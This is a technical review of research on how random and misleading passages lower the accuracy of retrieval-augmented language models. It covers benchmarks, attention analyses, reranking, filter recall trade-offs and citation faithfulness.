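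Random text also helped when the other passages came from a real retriever. Adding 15 random passages to four retrieved ones raised Llama 2's score from 18.7 to 25.3, a relative gain of 35%. Reddit posts and strings of random words worked too. Cuconasu and colleagues recommended retrieving three to five passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random text. They suggested that the extra text stops the model's attention from collapsing onto too few tokens, but did not prove it.

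### Why random text seemed to help

The benefit came mostly from the test's set-up. *The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) first reproduced the 2024 results, then changed the set-up one piece at a time. The original prompt required an answer of at most five tokens and included a code word for "no answer". The software cut off every output after 15 tokens and gave chat models plain text without the formatting they were trained on.

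Newer models reacted oddly to these rules. Llama 3 8B scored only 14.6 with the gold passage alone, because 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a blank line to fill in. With 12 random passages it scored 68.7, an apparent benefit from noise. Mazuryk and colleagues then used the proper chat format, allowed 100 tokens and dropped both the length limit and the code word. Llama 3 scored 87.0 with the gold passage alone and 85.1 with 14 random passages added. All five models they tested this way lost 0.2 to 2.6 points when given random passages. Llama 2 rose to 81.3 with the gold passage alone, 25 points above its original score. With a differently worded prompt, Qwen2.5 7B still gained about two points from random text, but no other model showed a steady gain.

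This correction also affects the other half of the 2024 result, because Mazuryk and colleagues confirmed the harm from hard distractors only under the original prompt. The fall from 56.4 to 37.8 therefore includes any effect of the prompt and is a poor guide to how much hard distractors harm a model that can answer normally.

### A score for how misleading a passage is

Until 2025, researchers mostly sorted irrelevant passages into two bins, random and distracting. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the bins with a number. They show the generator one irrelevant passage and the question, and instruct it to answer from the passage or to write a fixed phrase if the answer is not there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that it does not abstain:

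DE(q, p) = 1 − P(abstain | q, p)

If a generator is given only the Eskerby council notice and abstains with probability 0.15, the notice has a distracting effect of 0.85. If the same generator abstains with probability 0.99 on the soup recipe, the recipe's effect is 0.01. The score takes little computation because the model processes the prompt without writing an answer.

In one real example, models were asked which film featured the song "On the Road Again". The correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A distracting passage mentions the claim that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but describes it as a popular misconception. The passage's distracting effect was 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Falcon 3 3B still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* when it received the gold passage followed by this one.

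The size of the effect can thus differ greatly between models, but passages rank in much the same order across them. Amiraz and colleagues found high rank correlations across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They acknowledge that a model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory also gets a high score, even if the passage did not mislead it. They therefore recommend comparing scores only among passages for the same question.

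A test of whether the score predicts real errors put one extra passage beside the gold passage for Natural Questions. Hard distractors were defined as those with an effect above 0.8, and weak ones as those with an effect below 0.2.

| Model | Accuracy with the gold passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
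| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Within the Llama family, increasing model size from 3 to 70 billion parameters roughly halved the damage, but the largest model still lost six points to a single passage.

### What a reranker does to the distractors

Amiraz and colleagues then measured the passages that a search returns. They used about 4,700 questions from four datasets, a bi-encoder to search Wikipedia, and a cross-encoder to rerank the top 20 results. A separate model removed every passage that contained or implied the correct answer, so the average included only irrelevant passages.

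The distracting effect was highest at the top of the list and fell with rank. Reranking raised it further in roughly the first five positions. A cross-encoder gives high scores to passages that look like answers to the question, so an irrelevant passage can reach the top only if it looks like an answer. The generator uses similar cues to judge whether a passage contains the answer, so an irrelevant passage that the ranker scores highly is likely to mislead the generator as well. The council notice could mislead both because it names the footbridge and a reopening date, while the soup recipe would mislead neither.

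Reranking can still improve answers. The average leaves out the relevant passages, and a reranker moves more of those to the top too. In a follow-up that used the same measure, reranking BM25 results raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 51.2 to 59.3. But the irrelevant passages left after reranking are the most harmful ones, so a system that keeps a fixed number of top results will often keep a few of them.

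Amiraz and colleagues also fine-tuned two Llama models on such passages, using 800 questions with five passages each. Half of the examples had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and in the other half all five passages were distracting. The largest gain the paper reports over training on ordinary retrieved passages is 7.5 percentage points, for the 3B model on WebQA, which rose from about 42 to 49.7. The 8B model gained two to three points on three of the four question sets and lost a little on PopQA.

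Most of this gain came from questions where none of the passages contained the answer. On those questions from Natural Questions, the 8B model scored 32.0, compared with 19.9 after training on reranked passages. When a relevant passage was present, it scored 59.8, below the 63.2 it reached after training on reranked passages. The training taught the model to fall back on its memory, which improved overall accuracy but made it slightly worse at using good evidence. A third of each test set was also built the same way as the training passages.

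### Position in the prompt

Language models tend to use text at the start or end of a prompt better than text in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) asked in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* whether developers can exploit this by placing the best passages at the start or end.

In a controlled test with five passages, the position of the relevant passage had a modest effect on scores. When the other four were weak distractors, Qwen2.5 7B scored 82.7 with the relevant passage last and 79.0 with it second. A hard distractor also had more influence in last place, where it lowered scores to between 71.5 and 73.2, than in third place, where it lowered them to between 72.4 and 76.7.

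With real search results, the advantage disappeared. The researchers put the top five reranked passages in several orders, including the retriever's order, its reverse and two designed around the model's preferences. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 74.3 and 75.5 with all of them, and none was significantly better than random shuffling. Relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so any order that favors one also favors the other. With dense retrievers, more than 60% of the questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten, as measured with the 7B Qwen model.

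This fits Song and colleagues' finding that reordering the same five passages left F1 unchanged. If order within the prompt matters this little, a reranker helps mainly by choosing which passages go into the prompt.

### NoisyBench

The largest measured losses come from NoisyBench, which Lee and colleagues published in January 2026. It tests each of its eleven datasets under four conditions: the clean problem alone, and the problem with a random document, a random chat history or a hard distractor added. Each condition has 2,766 examples. The table covers the three retrieval datasets, and each cell gives the scores for the clean problem, with a random document and with a hard distractor.

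| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 / 65.1 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 81.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 / 51.2 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 41.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 / 53.4 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 / 50.2 / 41.5 | 65.0 / 60.0 / 28.0 | 75.0 / 64.0 / 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 / 41.2 / 31.7 | 75.8 / 66.0 / 29.0 | 70.0 / 68.0 / 16.2 |

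Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model on clean prompts, lost 51 points on MultihopRAG with hard distractors but only 3 with random documents. Its score barely changed on SealQA. The open model gpt-oss-120b lost only 5 points on MultihopRAG but 23 on SealQA. A model that scores well on clean prompts can therefore still lose many points, and the size of the loss depends heavily on the combination of model and question set.

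These numbers are hard to apply to a working system, partly because a language model wrote the hard distractors after seeing each question, whereas a retriever can only return what the collection holds. Written passages are not always more distracting than retrieved ones, though. In experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, a retriever with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage for about half of the questions, and the other methods, which included having a model write passages, did so for the remaining 48%.

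The headline averages also exaggerate the harm because they are harmonic means. The paper's largest fall, 80.6%, was for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose harmonic mean dropped from 32.4 to 6.3, mainly because it scored 0.8 on one tool-use task. The arithmetic mean of the same scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the harmonic mean fell 38% and the arithmetic mean 29%.

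The paper's text and results table also disagree on why Gemini's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 94.0 to 60.5. The text attributes the fall to random distractors, but the table lists 60.5 under hard distractors. Random documents lowered the score only to 90.0, and random chat histories to 84.0. The fall to 60.5 is therefore not evidence that random text alone undermines alignment, though that claim has some support from another alignment task, where a random chat history cut Gemini's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

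The benchmark results and the baselines in the RARE experiments differ even more on individual tasks than in the averages. With hard distractors, the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 28.0 on MultihopRAG in the benchmark results and 61.0 in the RARE baselines, a difference larger than most of the effects in question.

Lee and colleagues grouped the benchmark's prompts by how similar the distractor was to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Longer distractors did not produce longer reasoning, so the extra reasoning seems to come from confusion rather than from having more to read. Giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised their scores on clean prompts but lowered them on noisy ones.

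### Results on later models

*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with real documents. It started with 270 questions about 85 long documents and added two or four others of 10 to 40 pages each, either hard distractors or random documents. The hard distractors shared a subject with the source document, and the researchers checked that they did not contain the answer. The random documents were hard distractors from other questions, which kept the two groups similar in length. With four hard distractors, a typical prompt was about 380,000 characters long.

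| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Source and 2 random | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Source and 2 hard distractors | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Source and 4 random | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Source and 4 hard distractors | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

With four hard distractors, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3 each scored about six points lower, and both drops are statistically significant. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score barely changed. Only GPT-5 mini showed a clear difference between hard distractors and random documents, which was three to four points.

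These losses are far smaller than those in NoisyBench, although the prompts are much longer. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, and so does the kind of irrelevant text. A real report on the same subject as the source is less likely to suggest a specific wrong answer than a passage that a model wrote around the question. Luo and colleagues ran each condition only once on 270 questions, so a difference of one or two points could be chance. Two of their three models are also the small, fast versions in their families, so the study doesn't show how the largest current models would do.

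### How an unrelated sentence lowers the right answer's score

The council notice could mislead a generator because it gives a wrong year, but it is less clear why an unrelated sentence would do any harm. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, traced this harm inside the network. They looked at the logit, the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. When they put a text before the prompt "The capital of Germany is", the logit of the right token, "Berlin", changed as follows.

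| Text placed before the prompt | Change in Berlin's logit |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers did nearly as much harm as a false answer. If the other logits stayed the same, a fall of 2.3 in Berlin's logit would divide its odds by about ten. The sentence about France helped because it showed what kind of answer to give. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) had reported the same benefit. Llama 3.1 8B was more likely to complete a sentence about Argentina's language with "Spanish" when a sentence about Russia's language came first.

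The explanation involves attention heads, the separate units that perform attention in each layer. At the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, each head spreads its attention over the earlier tokens, and the weights add up to 1. The process has three steps:

1. Without extra text, certain heads draw mainly on the question, and what they add supports "Berlin".
2. When a sentence about computers comes first, part of their attention moves to it. What they bring from that sentence raises the scores of "computers" and related words, but has almost no direct effect on "Berlin".
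3. The heads now add less from the question itself, and this smaller contribution is what lowers Berlin's score.

Kukreja and colleagues call these intrusion heads. They selected about ten in each model, roughly 1% of the total, and left out the heads that pick answers out of useful passages. They then blocked the chosen heads from attending to the added text. Since the weights must still add up to 1, the blocked attention goes back to the remaining tokens. If P is what a head takes from the added text, U what it takes from everything else, and a the share of its attention on the added text, the output changes from

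P + U  to  U / (1 − a)

With a = 0.3, the mask makes the head drop P and multiply U by about 1.43, which removes the distraction and restores the question's contribution.

The researchers chose the heads once, using simple factual prompts, and masked the same ones on four tasks: two sets of arithmetic problems with irrelevant information, HotpotQA with extra Wikipedia paragraphs, and PubMedQA with extra abstracts. On average, masking recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to the distractors. If distractors cut a score from 70 to 60, that recovery would raise it to 65.7. Recovery was lowest on HotpotQA, the task closest to retrieval, at 48.5%. Masking 20 heads, including some that also handle useful evidence, recovered only 30.5%.

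When the researchers copied the model's internal state at the last token from a run without distractors, they recovered 97.6%, which suggests that most of the damage passes through that state. A working system can't do this because it has no run without distractors to copy from.

The study used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and the four in the main tests have only seven or eight billion parameters. The results may differ for RAG systems, which normally use instruction-tuned models. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, irrelevant text lowered the right answer's logit in every model except Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the instruction-tuned one. Mazuryk and colleagues also found only small losses from random passages in instruction-tuned models. The pathway is good evidence that unrelated text can do harm through a separate mechanism, but weaker evidence that the harm is large in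 current systems. The mask also needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on closed commercial models.

### Which text does harm, and to which models

The table shows how many points of accuracy the models in each study lost with each kind of text. The NoisyBench figures are based on each model's unweighted mean over the three retrieval tasks.

| Study | Models | Random or weakly misleading text | Hard distractors |
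|---|---|---|---|
| Mazuryk and colleagues, 14 passages | Five, 7–8 billion parameters | 0.2 to 2.6 | – |
| Amiraz and colleagues, one passage | Seven, 3–70 billion parameters | 0.5 to 5.4 | 5.9 to 11.5 |
| Luo and colleagues, four documents | Three commercial models | 1.5 to 3.7 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, one document | Seven reasoning models | 2 to 16 | 13 to 41 |

The main danger is irrelevant text on the same topic as the question. Random text usually lowers scores by a few points when the evidence is also in the prompt. It does more harm when the evidence is missing and the model must rely on its memory. In tests of this case by Yoran and colleagues, random passages lowered Llama 2's score by more than 10 points. Retrievers seldom return random text, though, because even their failures tend to be on the right subject.

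The best-supported estimate is that hard distractors lower scores by about 6 to 12 points for open models of up to 70 billion parameters that also have the gold passage. Within a family, larger models lose less, and some newer models lose almost nothing when the distractors are real documents. The losses of 30 points or more come from one benchmark, in which a model wrote distractors for each question. Those losses vary too much between models, and between runs of the same model, to serve as a forecast. They better indicate what a deliberately misleading passage could do to a capable model than what an ordinary search will do.

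## What removing irrelevant text recovers

A filter both removes misleading passages and shortens the prompt. If answers improve only because the prompt is shorter, a crude cut would do nearly as well as a trained filter, but if they improve because the misleading passages are gone, the filter has to pick out those passages accurately. Most tests of filters, including those in which Provence removed half or more of the text, cannot separate the two effects, because the filtered prompt is always shorter than the unfiltered one.

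### A small share of hard distractors

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, held prompt length fixed and varied only the mix of distractors. Each prompt contained one gold passage and enough distractors, each 100 to 150 tokens long, to reach a set length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The hard distractors were BM25 results that GPT-4o mini judged not to contain the answer. The others were either random Wikipedia passages or filler that repeated sentences such as "The grass is green." Each setting used 200 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA or HotpotQA.

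The paper summarises the damage with a drop ratio, the share of the total loss that comes from the first 10% of hard distractors:

drop ratio = [Acc(0%) − Acc(10%)] / [Acc(0%) − Acc(100%)]

Acc(10%) is the accuracy when 10% of the distractors are hard. If every hard distractor did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with the repeated filler making up the rest of the text.

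| Model | No hard distractors | 1% hard | 10% hard | 100% hard | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost 25 points in total, 14.5 of them from the first 10% of hard distractors, which gives the ratio of 0.58. (The paper's text attributes this ratio to Qwen2.5 7B, but that model's scores give 0.63.) This early drop appears on most of the question sets at this length, but it fades in short prompts. At 4,000 tokens, or about 30 passages, the first 10% of hard distractors did not lower Llama 3.1 8B's score, and a prompt full of them lowered it only from 89.0 to 82.5.

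### Why attention falls so fast

Gao and colleagues explain the curve with the softmax function, which turns an attention head's scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score z gets weight e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all tokens.

Suppose that tokens in the gold passage have the score z. Tokens in hard distractors score lower by a margin Δₕ, and tokens in weaker distractors score lower by Δₑ. Hard distractors resemble the gold passage, so Δₕ is much smaller than Δₑ. Let T be the number of distractor tokens and p the share of them that are hard. The sum at the bottom of the softmax then has four parts: the gold passage, the weaker distractors, the hard distractors, and the question with its instructions. Dividing all four by the gold passage's part gives the share of attention that the gold passage receives:

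attention(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a = T·e^(−Δₑ), b = T·e^(−Δₕ), and c is the fixed contribution of the question and instructions.

As p rises, the denominator D grows linearly, because each hard token that replaces a weaker one adds the same amount. Attention is the reciprocal of D, so most of its fall comes early, while D is small, and the curve then flattens out. The slope of the curve is −(b − a)/D², and its second derivative, 2(b − a)²/D³, is always positive, so the curve is convex.

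In a very long prompt a and b are large, and the 1 and the c hardly matter. Attention relative to a prompt with no hard distractors is then about

1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1))

and depends only on p and the ratio b/a, which equals e^(Δₑ − Δₕ). Gao and colleagues measured the two margins in Llama 3.1 8B, using the small group of heads that do most to find the relevant passage. The difference averaged 5.83, so b/a is about 340. One hard token therefore draws as much attention as 340 tokens of filler.

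| Share of hard distractors | Denominator, 1 + 339p | Attention on the gold passage, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 4.4 | 23% |
| 10% | 34.9 | 2.9% |
| 100% | 340 | 0.3% |

A filter that removes nine in ten hard distractors from the worst prompt only moves that prompt from the last row to the one above. The gold passage still gets less than 3% of the attention it would get without any hard distractors.

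These percentages are probably too severe because the formula leaves out the length of the gold passage. Strictly, a and b should both be divided by the passage's token count, about 125, which makes them too small for the 1 to be ignored. With Δₑ at 8, inside the measured range of 7 to 10, the last three figures become about 54%, 10% and 1%, and the curve is still steep at the start.

Accuracy falls far less than attention does. With 1% hard distractors, Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.5 points, and with nothing but hard distractors it still answered 62% of the questions. The model probably answered some of those from memory, since in the InstructRAG experiments Llama 3 8B scored 46.6 on Natural Questions without any passages. Models also seem to tolerate some loss of attention. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured both attention and error in 126,473 trials with five small models.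 Qwen2.5 1.5B lost almost no accuracy until its attention to the evidence fell to about 0.35, roughly half the level in a short prompt, and then its accuracy dropped quickly.

Reducing the share of hard distractors from 100% to 10% recovered 10.5 of the 25 accuracy points Llama 3.1 8B had lost and 7 of the 14 Qwen3-Next had lost, which is more than one would expect from the attention figures. Gao and colleagues also tried to sharpen attention by lowering the softmax temperature, which gives more weight to the highest scores, but accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors.

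### Deleting passages instead of replacing them

Those tests replaced the hard distractors with filler, whereas a real filter deletes passages and shortens the prompt. Gao and colleagues ran two more experiments to see whether the improvement comes from removing the distractors or from shortening the prompt. Both experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on all four question sets.

A procedure called Filter Hard started with a prompt in which 80% of the distractors were hard and 20% were random, then deleted about 20,000 tokens of hard distractors at each step. Filter Random started with the opposite mixture and deleted random distractors at the same rate.

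| Prompt length in tokens | Hard share under Filter Hard | Hard share under Filter Random |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 110,000 | 76% | 24% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 69,000 | 62% | 38% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

As the text was cut from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, accuracy rose by almost the same amount whichever kind of passage was removed. Filter Hard did better only at the last step, when few hard distractors remained. The paper's main results at 32,000 tokens give an idea of the size of that lead. On Natural Questions, with random passages as the rest of the text, Llama scored 83.5 with 3% hard distractors and 77.5 with 90%, while Qwen scored 61.5 and 45.5. The experiment did not test any share of hard distractors between 44% and 3%, so it does not show where careful filtering starts to help.

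The second experiment, proportional reduction, shortened the prompt over the same range but kept the hard share fixed at 20%, 50% or 80%. The three accuracy curves nearly coincide and rise as the prompt gets shorter. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy that filters recover at these lengths comes from shortening the prompt.

Proportional reduction is weaker evidence for this than Filter Random because it also deletes hard distractors. At an 80% share of hard distractors, it cuts them from about 105,000 tokens to 22,000. Filter Random left all 26,000 tokens of hard distractors in the prompt, and accuracy still rose. The attention formula does not predict that gain, because if a hard token outweighs 340 others, deleting the others should barely change the denominator. The likely reason for the mismatch is that Gao and colleagues measured the 340 ratio against repeated filler,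 and real passages draw more attention than filler. In 128,000-token prompts with no hard distractors, Qwen2.5 7B scored 68.0 with filler but only 44.5 with random Wikipedia passages.

Both filtering experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts at least thirty times as long as a typical five-passage prompt. The formula suggests that short prompts behave differently. With the gold passage's length included and Llama's hard margin of 2.5, four hard distractors would leave the gold passage with 1/(1 + 4e^(−2.5)), or about three quarters, of the attention. The Eskerby prompt would not show the collapse seen in the long prompts.

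### Length without misleading text

If shortening a prompt helps, longer prompts should lower accuracy even when nothing in them is misleading. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming with up to 30,000 tokens inserted between the evidence and the question. The researchers first checked that the models could still find the evidence. With essays as the extra text, Llama 3.1 8B copied out the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%. Scores also fell when the extra text was whitespace, and when it was masked so that the model could not attend to it but the evidence stayed just as far from the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, scores fell by 7.9 to 50 points.

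Liu repeated the masking test and added a control that Du and colleagues lacked, the same filler left visible. The task was to look up a four-digit code in a prompt of up to 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5 1.5B's score barely dropped when the filler was visible, but it dropped 46 points when the filler was masked. Masking creates a long gap in the position numbers that does not occur in training, so the drop reflects the gap rather than the prompt's length. Whitespace is also a poor neutral filler. On multiple-choice questions at 4,096 tokens, the same model scored 59.1 with no filler, 57.5 with neutral text and 36.0 with whitespace.

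This criticism does not apply to the essay result, since essays are ordinary visible text and Liu did not test them. Liu's lookup task also needs no reasoning. The two studies are consistent if length alone does little harm to finding a fact but some harm to reasoning with it. Stronger models seem to lose less. Even with 30,000 tokens of whitespace, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on the multiple-choice questions.

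Du and colleagues' remedy works much like a filter. The model copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new prompt that contains only that evidence and the question. On school mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral 7B's score from 35.5 to 66.7, compared with 70.6 without the essays. The evidence in this test was easy to find because it was a single block at the start of the prompt. On questions where the model had to find evidence among many documents, GPT-4o gained at most 4 points.

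### Misleading text at a fixed length

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of documents affects performance when the prompt length stays constant. The researchers used 2,417 multi-hop questions from MuSiQue, each with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which hold the evidence. They removed distractors and lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from the same articles, keeping the number of tokens and the position of the evidence the same. The larger Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, though Qwen2 did not change. When random paragraphs replaced the retrieved distractors, the large models did better as the number of documents grew. The drop in performance therefore comes from many competing sources on one subject, and removing whole passages can help even if the prompt gets no shorter.

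Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested a length closer to ordinary RAG, with 20 excerpts of 50 words each, about 1,500 tokens in all. The small model Phi-2 had an exact match score of 52.5 with the gold excerpt alone, 24.5 with 19 hard distractors added, and 30.5 when low-ranking passages replaced 15 of the 19. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 51.5, 22.0 and 26.5 in the same three conditions. Replacing about four-fifths of the hard distractors thus restored about a fifth of the loss or less, much as Gao and colleagues would predict. They did not test replacing all 19, so the rest of the loss could come from the last four hard distractors or from the length. With 80-word excerpts, Qwen's exact match did not recover at all.

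The kind of resemblance also matters. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 questions such as "What is Stannis Baratheon's castle?" over 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, with the answer in one record. Both models got every question right when the other 299 records were unrelated or covered other facts about the same fictional world. When those records followed the answer record's sentence pattern but named different characters, GPT-4.1 scored 96.7% and Claude 88.9%. When they were about characters with the same surname, the scores were 98.3% and 100%. Only Claude's 11-point fall is statistically significant, and more than a third of the calls to Claude failed, so it is uncertain which kind of resemblance does more harm.

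Accuracy falls far more steeply in two tests with direct contradictions. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a code among 50 distractor sentences, some of which had the same wording as the evidence but a different number. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 100% to 67% with one such sentence and to 7% with five. In Liu's lookup task, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other statement gave a different value for the same item, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. Nothing in these prompts shows which value is right, so they lack sufficient context in Joren and colleagues' sense, and a filter would have no basis for choosing which sentence to delete. These tests are therefore a poor guide to what filtering can recover. Real documents did far less harm in the tests by Luo and colleagues.

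### How precise a filter must be, and what it can afford to lose

Since the last few hard distractors cause most of the harm in long prompts, Gao and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize precision over recall and keep these passages out of the prompt. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) reports that moving the gold passages to the front is not enough, because the distracting passages still obscure them. But strict selection risks deleting the evidence, and another experiment by Ghaffari and colleagues measures how much harm this does.

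One experiment used 100 two-step questions from HotpotQA and surrounded the two gold passages with distractors, up to 512,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 answered each question once from the full text and once from only the 16 passages that BM25 ranked highest. The filter succeeded on a question only if it kept both gold passages. The table shows exact match as a percentage.

| Prompt length in tokens | Questions where the filter kept both gold passages | All passages | Filtered | All passages, where both gold survived | Filtered, where both gold survived |
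|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 94 | 66 | 64 | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| 32,000 | 92 | 65 | 65 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| 128,000 | 86 | 59 | 64 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| 256,000 | 82 | 59 | 58 | 62.2 | 68.3 |
| 512,000 | 79 | 57 | 59 | 59.5 | 70.9 |

The filter brought no detectable gain up to 32,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, it added 11.4 points on the questions whose evidence it kept, but only 2 points overall. On the 21 questions where it removed evidence, GPT-4.1 answered 10 correctly from the full text and 3 from the filtered text. Keeping 192 passages instead of 16 raised the filter's recall to 93% and its lead over the full text to 7 points (64 against 57), which is at the edge of statistical significance. The filtered prompt was still only about a twentieth of the full length.

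A simple rule follows from these numbers. Let r be the share of questions whose evidence survives the filter, g the gain in accuracy on those questions, and l the loss on the rest. The filter helps when r·g is larger than (1 − r)·l, which means

r > l / (g + l)

At 512,000 tokens, g was 0.114 and l was 7/21, or 0.33, so the filter needed a recall of about 75% to break even. At 32,000 tokens, g was only 0.022 and l was 0.25, which raised the break-even recall to 92%. This was the filter's actual recall, so its net gain was zero.

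In a prompt of a few passages, a filter has less room for error. Hard distractors lower open models' scores by about 6 to 12 points, so removing all of them could gain no more than that. If the answer is only in a company's private files, losing the evidence may lower the score by 80 points. A filter that removed every distractor would then need a recall of 87% to 93% to break even, and one that removed only some and gained 2 points would need 98%. For short prompts, a developer is therefore safer with a lenient threshold that lets a few doubtful passages through. For prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, a strict filter can raise scores overall even if it loses the evidence for one question in five.

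## Whether filtering makes answers more faithful or only more accurate

Nearly all the published gains from filters are gains in accuracy. FILCO, RECOMP, DSLR, Provence, XProvence, RankRAG and Information Gain Pruning all base their main question-answering results on agreement with a reference answer. So does *AttentionRAG* (2025), a pruner that reports exact match, correctness as judged by GPT-4, and how much it shortened the prompt. InstructRAG, which trains the generator rather than a filter, also measures citation support, but on only one of its five datasets.

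Exact match scores a correct answer the same whether the generator took it from a retrieved passage or from memory, but only an answer taken from a passage counts as a gain in faithfulness. In some of the Information Gain Pruning tests, the filter probably left no passages, so the generator answered from memory.

### Measurements with and without a filter

The clearest gain in faithfulness comes from legal question answering. In *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA* (Elganayni and Saleh, 2026), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered 1,116 questions about judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, citing passages in their answers. In the baseline, the models received the ten passages that a bi-encoder ranked highest. In the other conditions, the bi-encoder retrieved 50 candidates and a cross-encoder with 22 million parameters chose ten of them.

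One version of the cross-encoder was an off-the-shelf model trained on web-search relevance. Elganayni and Saleh trained the other to predict how much a passage influences the generator's answer. For each question, they removed one or two passages at a time from the prompt, measured how the probability of the generator's answer changed, and fitted a linear model that estimates each passage's contribution. The cross-encoder learned to predict this estimate from only the question and the passage.

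In the table, citation faithfulness is the share of cited sentences that an entailment model judges to be supported by the passages they cite. Claim recall is the share of the reference answer's statements that the generated answer covers.

| Who chose the ten passages | Mistral 7B, citation faithfulness | Mistral 7B, claim recall | Llama 3 8B, citation faithfulness | Llama 3 8B, claim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
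| Retriever alone | 74.76 | 13.27 | 72.80 | 11.30 |
| Off-the-shelf cross-encoder | 76.44 | 13.35 | 74.34 | 11.36 |
| Cross-encoder trained on influence | 79.78 | 13.75 | 75.50 | 11.42 |

Citation support rose by 5.0 and 2.7 points, but the answers covered almost none of the missing reference claims. An accuracy score would not have shown this gain. The ordinary reranker produced a third of the gain for Mistral and a little over half for Llama.

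The retriever ranked the paragraphs that legal experts had cited at 37 on average among its 50 candidates, which is worse than random order. The trained reranker moved them up to an average of 11 or 12. The gain would probably be smaller with a retriever that already ranks well.

The measure also doesn't penalize uncited claims from memory, because it covers only sentences that carry a citation. A high influence score doesn't mean a passage is true. A passage that misleads the generator changes its answer a great deal, so the Eskerby council notice could score high.

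*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) tested many more kinds of pipeline on far fewer questions. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers and scored them with the Ragas method, which counts supported claims. Adding a cross-encoder to a standard pipeline raised nDCG@10 by 0.084 and faithfulness by 0.02.

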